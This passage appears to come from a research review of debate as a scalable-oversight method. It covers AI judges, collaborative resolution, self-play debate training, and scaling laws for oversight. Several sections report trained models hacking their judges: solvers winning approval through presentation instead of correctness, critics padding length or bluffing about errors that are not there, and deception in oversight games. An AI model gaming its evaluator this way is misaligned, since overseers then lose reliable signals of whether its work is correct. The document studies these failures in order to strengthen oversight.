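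This is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. Both parts of the condition held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which part matters. The successful pairs were also the most capable. A later summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds results on mathematics and describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. This partly fits Irving and Askell's idea of a threshold, although here debate did not harm the weaker judges.

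Debate helped mostly by exposing wrong answers. In the successful pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers under debate than under consultancy, and rejected about as many right answers under both. Catching wrong answers is the more valuable correction in training, because accepting one rewards the model for producing it. A single critique was enough, since judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases when the researchers removed the later rounds of argument.

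However, the critic had no reason to mislead anyone, because it could agree with the answer and had not been trained to win. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that this was not adversarial debate but "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra help. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was not adversarial and said they wanted to test debate under optimisation.

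### Letting the advisers settle it themselves

If a judge is too weak to decide between two experts, the experts might resolve their disagreement before the judge decides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked two expert models to find the point that caused their disagreement, examine the evidence and change their answers if persuaded. A weaker model read up to five rounds of this discussion and gave the verdict. In the comparison debate, neither expert could change its answer.

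The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two experts had disagreed and exactly one had been right.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge reads a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads independent arguments from both experts | 57.0% |
| Judge reads a collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the answer of the better expert | 64.6% |

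In another test with one pair of experts, Jiang and colleagues sorted the judges into three groups by how well they did unaided. Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest group but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from a conflict, while weaker ones find it easier to verify a consensus.

The judges verified very little, though. The two experts agreed on about 98% of the questions, and the judge GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of its 607 agreed answers. It therefore nearly always accepted a wrong answer when both experts settled on one, and its accuracy depended almost entirely on which expert gave way. The last row of the table, calculated from each expert's published accuracy, shows that a supervisor who ignored the discussion and trusted the better expert would have been slightly more accurate.

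Resolution also depends on the experts' honesty, which Jiang and colleagues assume. Two deceptive models could agree on the same false answer. The result is useful for combining the opinions of cooperative models, but it doesn't show that a weak judge can supervise models that might deceive it.

### Debaters trained on the judge's verdicts

Instructing a model to debate leaves it roughly as persuasive as its developers happened to make it, but further training can change that. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to win debates about stories the judge couldn't see.

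They first trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Before this training, the judge sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Such a judge would have made consultancy look worse than it needs to be.

The debater learned through self-play, arguing against copies of itself. At each turn, the software generated two speeches, continued the debate from each and recorded the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer. Training then made speeches like the more successful one more likely. Training did not use the answer key, so the debater was rewarded for winning whether or not it was right. A separate model received similar training as a consultant.

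Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy in debates rose by 4 percentage points, a small but highly significant gain (p < 0.000001). Training also made the consultant more convincing, but it did not make the judge more accurate. The earlier *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) also combined a trained judge with self-play, but Arnesen and colleagues say this did not significantly raise accuracy.

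Their comparison of formats helps explain why having an opponent was useful. The figures are averages over all stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants separately, with the judge's two scores averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first and last rows appear without any exchange between the two sides. The judge benefits from hearing a case for each answer and from seeing the two cases together. The other two points may come from rebuttals, or from training against an opponent, which only the debaters had done. Rebuttals probably contributed little, because the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates.

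After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story and the consultant quoted 70% fewer, although the second figure is uncertain. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had not been used in the training. The versions of the debater that persuaded the original judge also tended to persuade GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for the consultant the correlation was only 0.51. The debater seems to have learned arguments that work on different judges, while the consultant seems to have learned partly what worked on the original one.

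### How a model comes to hack its judge

Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by answering correctly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can prevent it. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.

The team at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems on its own and did not change during training. They compared four arrangements:

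- **Solution only.** The model solves the problem and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- **Solution and critique.** The model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and argues against it.
- **Solution, critique and rebuttal.** The solver replies to the critic before the judge decides.
- **Answer key.** The reward comes from the known answer, which shows roughly how much the model could learn with a perfect judge.

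The judge assessed each solution eight times. If it sided with the solver six times, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model learned both roles. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results, except in the last arrangement.

They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let *a* be the number of right answers accepted, *b* wrong answers accepted, *c* wrong answers rejected and *d* right answers rejected. Then

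MCC = (a × c − b × d) / √[(a + b)(a + d)(c + b)(c + d)].

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 problems right. At first the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.61. Later it accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The share of answers the judge accepts has risen from 72% to 96%, although the model solves no more problems than before, and the MCC has fallen to 0.20.

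In the solution-only training, the reward also kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily and the solver's accuracy declined from its peak. The solver had learned to influence the judge through presentation as well as mathematics. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% with the solution only, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with the answer key. The critic recovered about 45% of what the solver had lost by learning from an imperfect judge. The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

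Hacking may have been delayed partly because the solver learned more slowly and so took longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the training of two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. But slower learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because debates with a critic that did not learn alongside the solver did no better than solution-only training.

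### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic can hack the judge too. In preliminary runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long replies. The researchers then penalised critiques that exceeded a limit set between 50 and 150 words, which kept the two sides in balance. They think debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

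This seriously qualifies the main result. The right word limit depends on the judge's weaknesses, which developers may not know. A word limit also restricts honest critics, who may need more space to explain a subtle error. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and would like to find less restrictive rules.

They also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The solution-only model then hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critique slowed the decline in reliability, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further, until the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a critique alone. Rebuttals had made no difference with the stronger judge. Debate improved the outcome in these trials even though many of the arguments were bad. The critic often bluffed about errors that weren't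 there, and the solver's rebuttals grew more emphatic.

The instructions given to the players hardly mattered by the end of training. Critics told to confirm correct solutions and critics told to attack every solution learned the same fault-finding behaviour, because both received more reward for winning. In another trial, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, but it learned during training to ignore this and solve the problems. Human studies that only instruct a model to argue may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model would argue after training.

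Other experiments had mixed results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that Wells and others, in concurrent work with a smaller model and easier mathematics, also saw the solver's accuracy rise, but that their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by generating up to 20 answers and keeping the one most likely to win. Without a critic, this selection raised the win rate and lowered accuracy. A round of criticism removed this effect, but the test used only ten programming questions. Optimising the critic as well brought no significant gain.

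Mathematics is also easier for the judge, because it can check a calculation. When people disagree about what counts as a good answer, the judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

### The size of the gap, or the quality of the judge?

As AI systems improve, the judge may fall further behind the models it supervises. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how this would affect oversight. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and used Elo ratings to relate general ability to the chance of winning. They applied this method to chains of oversight, in which each model supervises a stronger one.

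They estimated that with a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. In chess, a 400-point advantage means scoring about ten points out of eleven on average. Success fell further when the supervised system was stronger still. These figures are estimates from a model fitted to games, so they are better evidence for the direction of the trend than for the failure rate of any real system.

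Wang's experiments, which used a single solver and no critic, suggest that the judge's own quality may matter as much as the gap. In one comparison, a solver with half a billion parameters initially got 33% of the test problems right. When it was trained with a one-billion-parameter judge, the judge eventually accepted all its test answers, although the solver's accuracy had fallen to 2%. With a seven-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%.

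Across 12 combinations of solver and judge, the judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less deeply. In two comparisons that Wang had specified in advance, the solver fooled its judge sooner when the judge was further ahead of it, the opposite of what we would expect if a judge's lead over the solver protected it. But 12 combinations were too few to tell statistically whether the judge's initial ability or its lead over the solver better explains the results. Nearly all the judges were larger than the solver, so the experiment hardly covers judges weaker than the solver, the case that most concerns scalable oversight.

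### What an AI judge can stand in for

Experiments with AI judges have reproduced the best-established human finding about debate, that judges who can't see the source do better with two opponents than with one consultant who is assigned a side. They have also reproduced the weak effect of rebuttals that Parrish and colleagues found. More tentatively, both human and AI judges seem to benefit most from an opponent when the adviser is wrong. For these questions, it is reasonable to screen schemes with AI judges before paying people to test them.

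The size of an effect carries over less well from human to AI judges. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate beat consultancy by 10 points with human judges and by 22 with a model. When nothing is hidden from the judge, even the direction can differ. Carro and colleagues' debates helped people but mostly didn't help models. A model judge is also a poor substitute for people when studying a particular human bias. GPT-4o failed to predict the verdicts of the people it was imitating.

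In some future training, the judge may be an older model supervising a newer one, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider a natural way for AI development to proceed. Their experiment would then resemble the intended use quite closely, and its AI judge would not be standing in for a person. People would still have to decide whether to trust the older model, particularly on tasks without an answer key.

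None of these training experiments had people judge the trained debaters. Arnesen and colleagues came closest, using a judge trained on human verdicts. A human study could show people debates from the beginning, middle and end of training without telling them which stage each came from. If the debaters win more often but the judges become less accurate, training has taught the debaters to exploit people. Training a solver or consultant for as long without an opponent would show how much of the change is due to debate.

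The debaters would also have to be good at persuading people, because tricks learned against one model may not work on people. The researchers could train the debaters against a judge model tuned to human verdicts, then collect new human verdicts on the resulting debates and tune the judge again. They should include questions with nothing hidden and test debates both with and without a word limit. Some questions should have errors that experts marked in advance, as in *FindTheFlaws*.

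By the formula given earlier, such a study would need about 1,730 independent human verdicts at each of two stages of training to detect a change like the 4 points in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, say from 75% to 79%. Khan and colleagues' main experiment collected 953 in total. A smaller study could still detect a collapse in accuracy like that seen in model judges, which would be more urgent to know about.
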